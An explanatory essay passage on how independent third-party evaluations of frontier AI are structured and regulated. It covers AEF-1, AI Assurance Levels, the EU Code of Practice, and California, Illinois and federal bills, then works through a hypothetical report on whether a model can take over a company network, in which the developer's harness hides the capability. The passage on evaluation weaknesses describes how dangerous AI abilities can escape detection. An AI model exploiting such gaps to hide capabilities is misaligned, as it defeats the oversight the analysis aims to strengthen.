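The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1 in December 2025, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. One condition bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 can refuse work on worse terms, but the developer can then look for an evaluator that doesn't follow it. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce helped to write AEF-1, so it reflects what experienced evaluators need and their shared view of what a good evaluation is.

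Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, which they see as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would have more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

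The levels measure reliance on the company's word, which is only one kind of dependence. An audit could reach the second level and still use the developer's harness. Brundage and colleagues also expect higher-level auditors to disclose financial ties and work under standard terms. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The code allows exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It makes outside evaluation more common, but developers still find and appoint the evaluators themselves.

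American states have moved faster than Congress. The table gives the position in October 2026 as Kalkar and colleagues describe it.

| Scheme | Status | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Financial interests, poor access, suppressed findings | The developer can choose another evaluator |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | Reliance on the company's statements | Shared methods |
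| EU Code of Practice | In use by companies that signed it | The developer's freedom to do without outside evaluation | The developer appoints the evaluator |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Reliance on an evaluator's own claim to be independent and competent | Developers need not hire an approved evaluator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, audits from 2028 | The developer's freedom to avoid an audit, and the auditor's financial ties | The developer hires the auditor, who need not test the model |
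| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | The developer's freedom to avoid assessment or use an unlicensed assessor | Shared methods, and political control of licensing |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Use of unlicensed auditors | Shared methods, and political control of licensing |

Illinois will require audits, but its law names no body to approve the auditors. Combining it with California's law would help, because California will certify evaluators but won't require anyone to use them. In a Connecticut pilot with up to five approved evaluators, a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to seek an evaluation, but also to prefer a lenient evaluator.

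Both federal proposals would have the Commerce Department or its testing centre license the assessors, and both provide for assessments twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The other proposal would protect assessors from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This would stop developers from silencing assessors by threatening to sue, but it would also protect an assessor that carelessly missed a danger.

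Officials could also pressure assessors by threatening their licences. The administration has already stopped the testing centre from publishing its results, so assessors licensed by the same department might be reluctant to report unwelcome findings about American companies.

A law can also determine what evaluators look for. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft defines catastrophe as harm from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators working under such a law could be independent in every other way and still have little reason to look for smaller harms.

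### How to judge a published result

A reader of an outside evaluation can ask what the developer supplied at each of the seven stages. But *Audit Cards* found that most reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, or the kind of access they had. If a report doesn't mention a stage, a cautious reader will assume that the developer controlled it.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can't take over a well-defended company network. An outside evaluator then publishes a report saying that the model failed in all 40 attempts on four simulated networks.

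| Stage | What to ask | The hypothetical report | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does it match the developer's claim? | The networks had no defenders, so they were easier than those in the claim | Strengthens it, since the model failed even there |
| Tasks | Who wrote them, and has the developer seen them? | The evaluator wrote them and kept them private | Separate from the developer's test |
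| Checkpoint | Is it the released model, and were the safeguards off? | The final version, without safeguards | No obvious weakness |
| Elicitation | Whose harness, prompts and budget? | The developer's, throughout | A likely shared fault |
| Scoring | Did anyone read the logs? | Yes, and the harness had cut off 11 attempts early | Evidence that the fault is real |
| Interpretation | Does the conclusion go beyond the tests? | The evaluator says the model "lacks the ability" | Too strong |
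| Publication | Could the developer block it, and did the evaluator register it? | No veto, no important redactions, and a registered plan | Little risk of selective reporting |

If the model succeeded more than about 7% of the time and the attempts were independent, the evaluator would probably have seen at least one success instead of 40 failures. But this result only describes the model in that harness. The 11 interrupted attempts show that the harness can hide an ability, and the developer's own test used the same harness, so it could have missed the ability too.

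If the harness hides the ability in 20% of capable models, as in the earlier example, the report raises the reader's probability that the model lacks it from 0.769 to only 0.825, despite the private tasks and the registered plan. Hiring a third evaluator to use the same harness would add almost nothing. It would be cheaper and better to ask the first evaluator to rerun its tasks in a different harness, with staff who haven't read the developer's guide. Even if that harness missed 40% of capable models, another clean result would raise the probability to 0.922, provided its errors were unrelated to the earlier ones.
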